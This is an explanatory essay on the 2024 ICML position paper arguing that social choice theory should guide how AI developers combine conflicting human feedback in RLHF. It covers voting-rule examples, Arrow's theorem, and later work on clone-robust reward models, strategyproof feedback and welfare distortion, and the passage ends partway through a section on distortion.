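# "Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment": the 2024 ICML position paper by Conitzer and co-authors, and the work that followed

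## The paper, and the basics of preference training and voting theory

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that AI developers should use social choice theory to combine people's conflicting judgments about how a model should behave. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one collective decision, as in an election. The judgments are mostly comparisons. A company that trains a chatbot pays people to pick the better of two answers, then trains the chatbot on their picks. These people disagree, sometimes by accident and sometimes because they hold different values. Training settles each disagreement even if nobody has thought about how it should. The authors want developers to choose a rule for settling disagreements that they can defend.

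### Where the paper came from

The twelve authors come from several fields. Vincent Conitzer is a computer scientist who works on voting and game theory, and Stuart Russell co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Wesley Holliday and Eric Pacuit are philosophers who study voting rules, William Zwicker is a mathematician in the same field, and Nathan Lambert and Hailey Schoelkopf build open language models. Nine of the twelve are on the 27-name participant list for Social Choice for AI Ethics and Safety (SC4AI), a workshop that Conitzer, Holliday and the mathematician Jobst Heitzig organised at UC Berkeley on 6–8 December 2023. In a talk a month later, Conitzer (2024) was already asking which humans get to provide the feedback and how to weigh their views when they conflict.

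Lambert has left the frankest account of why such a meeting was needed. He specialised in reward models, the part of the training process that stores people's preferences, and by his own description others saw him as a leading figure in alignment. Yet he wrote in his newsletter Interconnects in April 2024 that he had "no idea" that whole subfields of economics studied the problems he was working on. He had gone to Berkeley mainly because some scientists he wanted to talk to would be there. What his colleagues treated as an implementation detail, such as whether several people should label the same response, turned out to have a literature behind it. (His interest did not last at that pitch. In his 2026 course on the subject, Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, gives the paper a single slide and calls it "one of the rabbit holes I used to spend more time in".)

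The first version of the paper appeared in April 2024 under a milder title, *Social Choice for AI Alignment: Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. The final version came out that July in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), in a track for position papers that the conference introduced that year. Papers in this track are expected to give a well-supported argument about what the field should do, while main-track papers are expected to present new results. This is why the paper has proposals and small worked examples but no experiments. Others would have to test whether its proposals improve on ordinary training.

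### How a model learns from comparisons

The authors mainly want to change reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions and train it further in three steps.

Developers first collect comparisons. The model generates two or more responses to a prompt, and an annotator says which is best. They ask for comparisons because people find it much easier to recognise a good answer than to write one. Annotators often also mark how strongly they prefer the winner (an early Anthropic interface had an eight-point scale), but Lambert notes that developers usually keep only which response won.

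Next they train a reward model, a learned function r that gives each response y to a prompt x a numerical score. The usual link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952. It assumes that the chance of an annotator preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂, given x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

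Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A response that leads by one point has about a 73% chance, and one that leads by two points has about an 88% chance. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities. To fit the scores, developers minimise −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over all the comparisons, which penalises the reward model heavily when it scores the rejected response well above the chosen one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the formula a useful approximation and "not a law of nature".

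Finally, developers train the language model. It writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want, developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the language model's behavior before this stage.

Disagreement between annotators enters at the second step, where the formula has a term for the prompt and a term for each response, but none for the person who made the comparison. Suppose a hundred annotators see the same pair, and sixty firmly prefer the first response while forty firmly prefer the second. The best-fitting scores put the first response ahead by ln(60/40), or about 0.41 points. The fit would be the same if all hundred were torn and each would pick the first response six times in ten. The reward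 model therefore comes out the same whether forty people want something different from what the language model will learn to do or there is no minority at all.

In the basic set-up that Conitzer and colleagues describe, only one annotator judges each prompt, so the developer would not see the split. Which view prevails then depends partly on who happened to get which prompt. They propose adding an explicit voting step, which turns RLHF into what they call reinforcement learning from *collective* human feedback.

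### Written principles

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022 for its Claude models, replaces some of the human comparisons with a written list of principles. Lambert's *Lecture 7* describes the original version as having two stages. In the first, the model answers a prompt, draws a principle from the list, criticises its answer against that principle, and rewrites it. After several rounds, developers fine-tune the model on the final answers. In the second stage, a model receives a prompt, two responses and some of the principles, and picks the response that fits them better. These picks replace the annotators' comparisons, and the rest of RLHF is unchanged.

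This removes many annotators from the process, but it leaves open who writes the principles. People who disagree about which of two answers is better will probably also disagree about which principles to include, and the method has no way to resolve that disagreement. It also provides little guidance for handling principles that conflict with each other. In the original version, the result could depend on which principle the model drew and how it interpreted that principle.

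So far the principles have mostly come from the developer. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) has two lead authors, Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith of Anthropic, and its byline also includes several Claude models. Anthropic consulted outside experts about it, and has separately experimented with asking members of the public for principles.

Both methods have changed since the paper came out. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and code. Disagreement between annotators matters little for those tasks. For tasks without checkable answers, *JudgmentBench* (2026) identifies preference comparisons and rubrics (lists of written criteria for grading a response) as the two dominant forms of supervision.

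Many of the comparisons now come from AI models instead of people. Lambert reports that AI feedback became the default, and price explains why. He estimates that a human comparison costs between one and ten dollars or more, and an AI comparison less than a cent. Leading labs still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and the exact mix of human and AI feedback behind the latest models is not public. Written principles have also become more central. Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that it treats the constitution as the final authority on how Claude should behave, and that Claude itself uses the document to generate training data and rank possible responses.

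I think it is fair to say that the problem has moved without going away.

When a model compares responses, whoever wrote its instructions has the influence the annotators used to have. A developer who wants those instructions to reflect more than one person's view still has to combine what different people say.

### Arrow's theorem

The best-known result about combining preferences is discouraging. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow considered procedures that take each voter's ranking of three or more options and return a single collective ranking. He required a procedure to work for every possible set of ballots and to return a consistent ranking, so if it puts A above B and B above C, it must put A above C. He then added three more conditions.

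- Unanimity: if every voter ranks x above y, so does the collective ranking.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: whether the collective ranking puts x above y depends only on how each voter ranks x against y, and not on where they place any third option.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no single voter whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows, whatever the others think.

Arrow proved that no procedure meets all of these conditions.

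Majority voting puts x above y whenever more voters prefer x to y. This rule satisfies all three conditions on the list, but it does not always produce a ranking. Majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and in such a majority cycle every option loses to another. A reward model can never reproduce a cycle, because it gives each option a numerical score, and if A scores higher than B and B higher than C, then A must score higher than C. If the annotators' majorities form a cycle, the model's scores will fail to match at least one of those majorities.

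Theorists usually get around this result by weakening independence of irrelevant alternatives. Few people want to give up unanimity or accept a dictator, and independence is a stronger requirement than it first appears. To break a cycle sensibly, a rule has to take the whole pattern of votes into account, so its ranking of A against B will depend partly on how people voted on C. Without full independence, many reasonable rules become available, but they can give different results for the same votes.

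### Twenty-three voters and three winners

Conitzer and colleagues illustrate this with 23 voters and three options, which one can think of as three responses to the same prompt.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count gives an option one point for every option ranked below it on each ballot, so with three options, a first place earns two points and a second place earns one. C wins with 25 points, from 6 first places and 13 second places. B has 24 points, from 9 and 6, and A has 20, from 8 and 4. This rule matters especially for AI because researchers have proved that standard RLHF behaves like it under certain conditions.

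Instant runoff counts only first places and removes the option with the fewest until one has a majority. B starts with 9, A with 8 and C with 6, so C is removed. Four of C's supporters rank A second and two rank B second. A therefore beats B by 12 votes to 11, although it came last under Borda.

Ranked pairs ranks options using their head-to-head results. Here A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8, which is a majority cycle with margins of 1, 3 and 7. The rule accepts these results from the largest margin to the smallest, skipping any that would form a cycle with those already accepted. It accepts C over A, then B over C, and skips A over B. The final ranking is B, C, A.

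Each option has now won once on the same ballots, and there is a case for each. C is the first or second choice of 19 of the 23 voters. A wins the final contest after the option with the fewest first places is eliminated. The ranking that puts B first overrules only one majority, which has a margin of a single vote, whereas the instant-runoff ranking (A, B, C) overrules the largest of the three majorities and the Borda ranking (C, B, A) overrules the other two. The ballots alone do not settle which of these considerations should count most, so someone has to choose the rule, and here that choice decides the outcome.

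The same ballots show what can go wrong if we weaken independence. Suppose that two of the nine voters who ranked B, C, A move A up a place, to B, A, C. No one has changed their ranking of B against C, but C falls from 25 Borda points to 23 while B stays at 24, so B now wins. This matters to developers because the options on the ballot are whatever responses the model happened to produce.

The example is built so that the rules give different results. They will often give the same result when one response is clearly the favourite, and the example does not show how often they differ on real annotators' rankings. It does show that a developer who combines rankings is using some rule, even without having chosen one.

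The workshop that produced the paper became a series, and SC4AI lists further meetings at AI conferences in October 2024, May 2025 and February 2026. *Call for participation* (Heitzig, 2026) announced a second session for the day after the 2026 meeting in Paris, with a talk by Conitzer on a research agenda for the field.

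## What the authors propose: an explicit voting step in training

Since developers cannot avoid using some rule, Conitzer and colleagues want them to choose it deliberately. They expect this to make systems fairer, because more people's views go into them. They also expect feedback on questions of fact to be more accurate, because a varied group is less likely to miss something important, and they expect people to accept a system more readily if they had a say in it.

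The accuracy claim has the most theoretical support. If three annotators each judge a factual claim correctly 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 78% of the time. The gain shrinks if the annotators tend to make the same mistakes, for example because all three trust a confident tone. The authors give reasons to expect improvements in fairness and buy-in, but no evidence from AI training.

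They also warn that developers who improvise instead may build systems that represent people badly, marginalise whole groups, and sow conflict between those groups or between the AI systems that represent them. One example of improvising is the first version of Constitutional AI, whose developers wrote that they had chosen its principles "in a fairly ad-hoc way".

### Contradictory majorities

"Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment" raises the objection that diverse feedback will be inconsistent and that a system trained on it will behave erratically. Its example has three evaluators who agree that a model should give an output if and only if the output is both safe and helpful.

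| | Safe? | Helpful? | Give the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | yes | no | no |
| Evaluator 2 | no | yes | no |
| Evaluator 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each evaluator is consistent, but the majority verdicts contradict the principle that all three accept.

Conitzer and co-authors reply that social choice theorists have studied such contradictions for decades and know how to avoid them. One common remedy is to allow only consistent verdicts and pick the one closest to what people reported. In this example, if we measure closeness by counting how many of the nine individual answers a verdict contradicts, three verdicts tie for closest. "Safe, unhelpful, withhold", "unsafe, helpful, withhold" and "safe, helpful, give" each contradict four answers. These are the evaluators' own positions, so whoever breaks the tie decides whether the user sees the output.

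The developer often makes that choice earlier, by deciding what to ask the evaluators. The output passes if they vote separately on safety and helpfulness, but fails if they vote on it as a whole.

### What people could vote on

In most RLHF, the options are a few responses the model has produced for one prompt. Another approach is to treat every possible response as an option and let people write the one they want. In principle, people could also vote on the model's parameters, but nobody could understand the options.

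A vote could also choose a probability distribution over responses. Chatbots already pick their words partly at random, so the vote could set how often each answer appears. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that this may be fairer on controversial questions, where any fixed answer leaves out something that one side thinks important. Voters would only need to rank responses, because some voting rules turn rankings into a distribution. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) develops this idea. A language model already acts as a voting rule of this kind because it assigns a probability to every response, so the developer's task is to pick a rule with good properties and fine-tune the model towards it. However, the fairness only appears across many conversations, because someone who asks once gets only one answer.

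The middle option in "Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment" is to elect a small set of responses that together reflect what voters want, and show them to the user as a list. This works better for a question about abortion than for a request for working code.

"Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment" proposes that a feedback format should be natural for people to give, informative about their values, and usable in training. Open-ended comments are natural and informative, but the methods of 2024 could not use them in training. Sorting responses alphabetically is easy to do and easy to train on, but it reveals nothing about anyone's values. Ranking neural networks by inspecting their weights would be usable, but it is neither natural nor informative. Conitzer and co-authors would consider letting each person choose a format, such as a partial ranking, an imprecise rating ("between 7 and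 9") or free text, which a language model could then convert into ratings.

### Four places to put the vote

The proposals start from ordinary RLHF, with a single annotator ranking several responses to each prompt.

The simplest change is to replace the single annotator with a jury of several people who rank the same responses. A voting rule merges their rankings into one, and the developer fits the reward model to it. "Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment" calls this "RLCHF using aggregated rankings". It needs no new technology, but a jury of seven costs seven times as much per prompt as one annotator. The merged ranking also discards the margin of the vote, so the reward model is trained on the same ranking whether the jury split four to three or was unanimous. And the jury only votes on the training prompts. For any other prompt, the reward model has to extrapolate, and its scores may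 not match what a jury would have decided.

The next proposal moves the vote to after the model has learned about people's preferences. Here the developer trains a model ψ that predicts how a particular person would rate a response, given some features fᵢ of that person. The developer then generates features for N simulated people who together represent everyone the system affects, and combines their predicted ratings with a welfare function W:

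ϱ(x, y) = W(ψ(x, f₁, y), …, ψ(x, f_N, y))

The combined rating ϱ serves as the reward for response y to prompt x. The choice of W can change which response gets the higher reward. Suppose three simulated people rate one response 9, 9 and 2, and another 6, 6 and 6. The first response gets the higher reward if W is the mean (6.7 against 6), but the second does if W is the lowest rating (2 against 6). Either way, the method assumes that one person's 6 means about as much as another's.

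It also assumes that ψ predicts people well. Conitzer and colleagues hope that it would do so for evaluators, prompts and responses similar to those in its training data. Later experiments suggest that accuracy depends heavily on what the features contain. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) describes a project that simulated 1,052 individuals, based on interviews with a representative US sample. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* reports that, when built from interviews and surveys together, the simulations predicted people's survey answers 86% as accurately as those people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. With demographic information alone, the figure was 74%, and accuracy varied more between racial and ideological groups. This is worrying for the proposal, because demographic data are the cheapest features to collect, and a developer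 who relied on them would misrepresent some groups more than others. Rating chatbot responses is also a different task from answering a survey, and people may be harder to predict at it.

A third option uses the same predictions but drops reinforcement learning. The simulated people vote on candidate responses, and the developer trains the language model to imitate the winner. Because the vote only has to produce a winner, the developer can use any voting rule, including ones that give no numerical scores. The simulated people can also choose three responses, which the developer merges into one answer. But the winner won't be good if none of the candidates is, and training on the winner doesn't teach the model how narrowly the other responses lost. The authors compare their simulated decisions to earlier work on consensus-finding, including a project, described in *Language Agents as Digital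 Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025), that fine-tuned language models to stand in for individual members of a group.

Nobody appears to have published results for a chatbot trained by any of these three methods. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls some links between alignment and other explicit aggregation rules "preprint-level rather than settled practice".

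The most radical proposal holds a vote each time a user sends a prompt. The model writes many candidate responses, simulated people vote on them, and the user sees the winner. The language model needs no preference training, but each answer takes a lot of computation. With 20 candidates and 1,000 simulated voters, one answer requires 20,000 predicted ratings.

Freedman, who co-wrote the position paper, has since built a small demonstration. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) reduces the computation needed by describing each juror as a weighted combination of a few shared scoring functions. The system scores each candidate response once on every function, then calculates the jurors' ratings from those scores with simple arithmetic. The demonstration used six moral concerns, such as care, authority and purity, and fictional annotators from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries whose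 weights reflect how values are thought to have changed. Juries of 30 voted under four voting rules on responses to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft.

When all the jurors came from one century, the four rules produced the same winner in seven of nine cases. With jurors from all three centuries, they did so in only one of three. In the other two, the winner under plurality and instant runoff was the 16th-century jury's favourite, while the winner under Borda and Copeland's method (which counts head-to-head wins) was the 20th-century jury's. The winner also depended on which jurors were drawn. Freedman drew each jury 200 times, and in these two cases the most frequent winner under each rule won between 41% and 80% of the draws.

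As in the 23-voter example, the choice of rule matters most when people disagree. But this test involves no real people and only three questions, so we can't infer from it how often the rule would matter for an actual chatbot. It does illustrate a practical advantage of voting this late. If a society's values change, the developer can recruit new jurors without retraining the language model.

Other researchers want to consult simulated people without holding a vote. *For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice* proposes that a model ask simulated members of a suitable population for their views, combine these into an answer, and show the user whom it consulted. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) works out how few simulations this requires. Under their assumptions, a random pool of roughly ten thousand could represent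 eight billion people, and the model would need to query only about ten members of that pool per question. Large groups with similar views would still get approximately their share of the ten.

The guarantee weakens as the simulations get worse. The experiments could not measure this because the researchers had no access to people's actual preferences. They instead tested whether the selected simulations represented the rest of the pool, and their method did better than two simpler ones on political questions and on personal advice. A selection can pass this test perfectly and still misrepresent the population if the whole pool misrepresents it in the same way.

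### Voting on text that nobody has seen

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, agree that voting theory can help, but point out that its standard results don't carry over directly. An election has a fixed list of candidates, and theorists often assume that every voter ranks all of them. In RLHF the possible texts are unlimited, each annotator sees only a handful, and few annotators see any given one. The goals also differ, because an election picks a winner, while a reward model has to score text that did not exist when the annotators gave their preferences.

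Their solution is to describe texts and voters using the same features. Each text is a prompt with its response, represented by a list a of numbers for its features. Each voter i has a matching list θᵢ of how much they value each feature. Their reward for the text is ⟨θᵢ, a⟩, the sum of the products of matching entries. Voters are a sample from a wider population. A voting rule is any function f that scores every possible text, including texts no one has judged.

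This lets them restate the classical conditions. Unanimity, for instance, requires that if every voter in the population values a over a′ by more than some margin ε, then f(a) exceeds f(a′) by more than ε. The condition applies to unseen texts and unseen voters, so a reward model can violate it by generalising badly even if it fits its training data perfectly.

Some translations change the original meaning. Condorcet consistency normally requires a rule to choose the option that wins every head-to-head majority vote, if there is one. Dai and Fleisig's version instead compares how much voters value a and a′ on average. If 60 people prefer a by one point and 40 prefer a′ by three, most people prefer a, but a′ scores 0.6 points higher on average. Their condition would therefore require a′, the minority's choice. That may well be the right result, since the minority cares more, but it is no longer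 majority rule.

Later theorists have adopted a similar set-up, but the problem is still hard. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) reports that earlier work showed that, even with structured options and voters, one cannot in general identify an option whose total welfare is within a constant factor of the best.

I think the objection applies most strongly to the jury proposal, because people vote on only a few responses and the reward model has to generalise to all the others. Voting when the model answers largely avoids this, since there is a short, fixed list of candidates and every simulated voter can rate all of them. Ordinary election theory then applies, but only to the simulated voters, so the system still has to generalise when it predicts what real people would think of a new text.

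### Strategic feedback

People who know that their feedback shapes a model may not report it honestly. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with three evaluators who rate a response from 0 to 10. One thinks it deserves a 3 and expects the other two to give it a 6. Honest ratings would average 5. If the first evaluator reports 0 instead, the average falls to 4, which is closer to the 3 that evaluator wanted. The median is 6 either way, so the evaluator would gain nothing by misreporting if the median were used instead of the average.

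A rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a better result by misreporting. The median is strategyproof when each person wants the final rating to be close to their own. But it also doesn't reflect how strongly the first evaluator objects, so an honest 3 has the same effect as an honest 5. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that, without such a restriction on what people want, every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards dishonesty. The restriction may not hold in RLHF, where people presumably care about what the model does, not about the rating itself.

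Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, with one existing method for combining several people's preferences, a single dishonest labeller can in the worst case make the resulting model almost arbitrarily bad. The labeller does this by claiming a strong preference about a feature that nobody, including the labeller, cares about. A strategyproof method, which fully protects against such manipulation, cannot guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable average welfare with k labellers, because it must either always follow one labeller or always choose between the same two options.

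They therefore settle for a method that is approximately strategyproof. It estimates how much each labeller values each feature, and puts a margin of error around the estimates. Then it takes the median across labellers, separately for each feature, and chooses the model behaviour that does best under the least favourable medians within the margins of error. With d features and n comparisons per labeller, the most anyone can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), provided the comparisons cover the range of possible behaviour. The loss in welfare, leaving out constants and logarithms, is at most about

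√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

The first term is the welfare lost by using a median where a mean would maximise welfare, and it shrinks as the number of labellers grows. The second comes from estimation error and grows with the number of labellers. Doubling the number of labellers without increasing the second term requires four times as many comparisons from each labeller, or eight times as many in total. The guarantee also assumes that the model can set its average level of each feature independently of the others, which isn't true of real text, since a response can't be both very short and very detailed.

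*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, August 2026) is more favourable to ordinary RLHF. It proves that, under certain conditions, a model trained on pooled comparisons has the same effect on everyone's welfare as a lottery that picks a labeller at random for each question and follows their choice. If labellers always choose the response they prefer, the lottery is strategyproof, meaning that a dishonest label can only make the model less likely to do what that labeller wants.

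The condition about labellers matters because someone who prefers a response only slightly, and would honestly pick it six times in ten, gains by picking it every time. Once everyone votes that way, no one can exaggerate further. The proof also assumes that the training questions match those the model will face in use, that preferences are linear in known features, and that the model picks responses at random in proportion to their fitted scores. The last assumption fails if a developer pushes the model hard towards the highest-scoring response, which may explain why Kleine Buening and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion.

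Even when the result holds, the lottery can serve people badly. If a small group cares intensely about something and a large majority is mildly opposed, the lottery will usually select what the majority prefers, and the resulting welfare can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the best achievable. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not find this pattern in four sets of real choices, including one of 2,387 people's preferences between chatbot responses. The welfare loss there was limited, although some people still did worse than if the model had chosen at random.

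Dai and Fleisig consider strategic feedback less of a concern in RLHF than in elections, because there are so many possible texts and the outcome is a scoring function instead of a single winner. They cite research on a simpler learning task in which about 10% of evaluators had to coordinate to change the result substantially. They think poor incentives, incomplete instructions and cognitive biases are probably more common problems than deliberate manipulation. This is compatible with the worst-case theorems, which show what one labeller could do in an unlucky case but not how often it happens.

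Dai and Fleisig are probably right about paid annotators who label whatever prompts they receive. These annotators have little to gain from steering the model and may not know how their labels will affect it. The worry becomes more serious if developers do what Conitzer and colleagues recommend and invite the people a system affects to help shape it. Political campaigns and companies would then have a reason to take part, and they could do so online under several accounts.

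## Does ordinary preference training handle disagreement badly?

Juries, simulated voters and strategyproof rules all have drawbacks compared with ordinary RLHF, so they are worth using only if it handles disagreement badly. Critics of RLHF start from a theorem about which voting rule it already uses.

### Ordinary training as a Borda count

The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) states the theorem for a single prompt. Suppose developers draw pairs of responses at random from some pool and know, for every pair, the share P(y ≻ z) of annotators who prefer y to z. Suppose also that the reward model can give each response any score, whatever scores it gives the others. The Borda score of y is its average win rate, the average of P(y ≻ z) over all responses z in the pool.

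When the Bradley–Terry model fits as well as it can, a small change to any one score r(y) no longer reduces the loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives, for every response y,

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y ≻ z) = Borda(y)

So the model's predicted win rate for each response equals its actual win rate. The predicted win rate is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, which means a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward. The equation appears in Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on ranking tournament players, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell applied the result to RLHF in 2023.

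*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* illustrates the consequence with five people choosing a colour. Two rank the colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Red gets 7 Borda points, blue 6 and green 2. But blue is the Condorcet winner, because it beats each of the other colours by three votes to two. The best-fitting rewards are about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green. The reward model would predict that people choose red over blue 58% of the time, although only 40% of them prefer red.

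*Jackpot!* treats this as a counterintuitive failure, but one argument for red is that nobody ranks it last, while two people rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues say that Borda rewards broad acceptability, and the usual complaint is that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. Whether that is a fault in a chatbot depends on the question. Still, the example shows that ordinary training can overrule a majority.

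### Near-duplicate responses

Borda scores depend on which other responses are in the pool. Conitzer and colleagues singled this out as a problem for chatbots, because a language model that answers the same question several times will often give nearly the same answer in different words. Voting theorists call such options clones.

Suppose 60 voters prefer A to B and 40 prefer B to A, so A wins. Then a third option is added, a copy of B that everyone finds slightly worse. If a voter's first choice gets 2 points, their second 1 and their third 0, A gets 120 points, B gets 140 and the copy gets 40. B now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

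Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, turn this into a requirement for reward models. Adding a near-duplicate of a response should barely change the existing rewards, and the duplicate should get almost the same reward as the original. They prove that standard training doesn't meet this requirement and propose a weighted version that does. Each response gets a weight equal to the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the pool. They then multiply the training loss for each comparison by the weights of both responses, so near-duplicates split the influence that one of them would have had alone.

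Suppose that out of 100 voters, 60 prefer A to B, 60 prefer A to C, and 75 prefer B to C. If an option gets a point each time a voter prefers it to another option, A leads B by 120 points to 115. Adding a near-copy of C, with the same results against A and B, gives A 60 more points and B 75 more, so B leads by 190 to 180. If the two versions of C share C's original weight, A leads again.

The guarantee depends on how developers measure the distance between two texts. A measure that groups answers by wording could treat "yes" and "no" versions of the same paragraph as clones. The guarantee also depends on people's choices changing gradually with the text, so that they choose between near-duplicates almost at random. The example with 60 and 40 voters doesn't meet this condition, because everyone prefers B to its copy. If A has half the weight and each version of B has a quarter, B still wins,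 with a weighted win rate of 57.5% against 55% for A (counting a response against itself as a tie).

Procaccia and colleagues also tried their method on language models, some of which wrote answers to a single prompt while others acted as annotators. Adding clones changed the standard reward model significantly more than the weighted one. The problem can therefore arise in trained neural networks, but an experiment with one prompt and no human annotators can't show how much it matters in practice.

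### Overruling everyone

Borda does at least respect unanimity. But the theorem assumes that the model can score each response separately, and real reward models use the same parameters to score every text. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove that unanimity can fail when the parameters are shared. They describe texts by features, as Dai and Fleisig do, and both the voters and the reward model score a response by a weighted sum of its features.

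In outline, two thirds of voters in their construction value two features equally, while the other third dislike the first feature and don't care about the second. Responses a, b and c have features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), so the larger group ranks them a, b, c and the smaller group ranks them c, b, a. The best-fitting rewards are evenly spaced, at about 0.94, 0.47 and 0. The only weights that produce these rewards are about 0.47 for the first feature and 0 for the second.

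Suppose each response now has a near-duplicate, with the duplicate of c at (−0.01, 0.02). Both groups prefer this duplicate to c. The larger group prefers it because it gains more on the second feature than it loses on the first, and the smaller group because it has less of the first feature. But adding the duplicates barely changes the fitted weights, because the disputed comparisons between very different responses affect the loss much more. The reward model therefore ranks c above its duplicate, even though every voter prefers the duplicate.

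Training on majority votes instead of individual votes doesn't solve this. Ge and colleagues prove that any linear rule of this kind that uses only the majority's preference on each pair of responses must sometimes violate unanimity. Their alternative adapts Copeland's method. It considers only the responses that some set of feature weights could rank first without reversing a unanimous preference, and it gives first place to the one with the most head-to-head wins. It fills each later place in the same way. A computer can do this efficiently. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical and that they weren't trying to outperform existing RLHF.

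The problem can persist even when the reward model is more flexible. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show this for polynomials of any fixed degree and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given suitable limits on their parameters. They conjecture that the same is true of deeper networks and transformers. Their construction uses only three voters and two features, but the number of responses in it grows with the model's flexibility, reaching 112 for a polynomial of degree 10.

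They explain the failure by noting that when voters disagree, a confident prediction is badly wrong for some of them, so the loss discourages large weights. Comparisons that are common, or that involve very different texts, then have the most influence on how the model distributes its limited weight. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that linear reward models respect unanimity if the difference vectors between compared texts cover every direction equally and all have the same length. Developers could rescale the vectors, but covering every direction might require new data.

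Unanimous preferences are rare among hundreds of annotators. Hollender and Kraiczy think the result matters more for Constitutional AI, where the voters are a few written principles. There, a response could be less helpful and more toxic than another and still get a higher reward. But in the constructions for linear, polynomial and neural-network rewards, the misranked responses are almost identical, so a user would hardly notice the mistake. The proofs do not establish how often larger mistakes occur.

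### The case for ordinary training

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF works well in practice if it violates many basic requirements of voting theory. They answer that developers usually pay only one person to label each pair, because a second label would double the cost. Every win rate in the data is then either 0 or 1, so a response's Borda score depends only on how many other responses it beat. If one response beat all the others, making it the Condorcet winner, RLHF gives it the highest reward.

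The same is true if several people label each pair and the developer trains only on the majority's choice. Ordinary training then ranks responses by Copeland's method. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems reduce their labels to majority votes this way. For the five people choosing a colour, Copeland's method gives blue two wins, red one and green none, so blue comes first. Like the jury proposal, it ignores the margin of each vote.

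With single labels, the result is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose we independently pick one of the five members at random to label each pair of colours. Red always beats green, because everyone prefers it, and beats blue with probability 0.40, so red wins both its comparisons with probability 0.40. Blue wins both with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. With the remaining probability of 0.24, blue beats red, red beats green and green beats blue, and all three get the same reward. Blue, the majority's favourite, is less likely to come first than red. The theorem still holds, but its "majority" is the majority of the collected labels, and here each pair has only one person's label.

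Conitzer and colleagues start from a basic set-up in which one person instead ranks all the responses to a prompt. Xiao and colleagues cite InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, for which each labeller ranked between four and nine responses, giving 6 to 36 comparisons. If one of the five people, picked at random, ranked all three colours, blue would come first with probability 0.6 and red with probability 0.4. This is better for the majority, but the result still depends on who is picked.

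The defence works best for a reward model that learns each prompt separately, but developers need one that generalises across prompts. If a thousand users ask for a colour in slightly different words, and a different annotator labels each comparison, a model that treats these prompts alike will in effect be trained on the original percentages, and will favour red again.

Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour of current RLHF "largely incidental", a by-product of the cost of labels. They warn that developers who start collecting several labels per pair will lose this behaviour unless they combine the labels before training. Conitzer and colleagues propose a similar step for juries but leave the choice of voting rule open.

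### How much welfare is lost

Finding the majority's favourite isn't always the best aim, since a minority may care much more. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask instead how well RLHF serves people on average. They assume that each person i values each response y at some number uᵢ(y) between 0 and 1, and prefers y to z with probability

σ(η(uᵢ(y) − uᵢ(z)))

The parameter η (also written β) measures how reliably people choose what they value more. If η is 10, someone who values one response 0.2 more than another picks it 88% of the time, and someone who values it 0.6 more picks it 99.8% of the time. The second person's preference is three times as strong, but they pick the response only about 12 percentage points more often.

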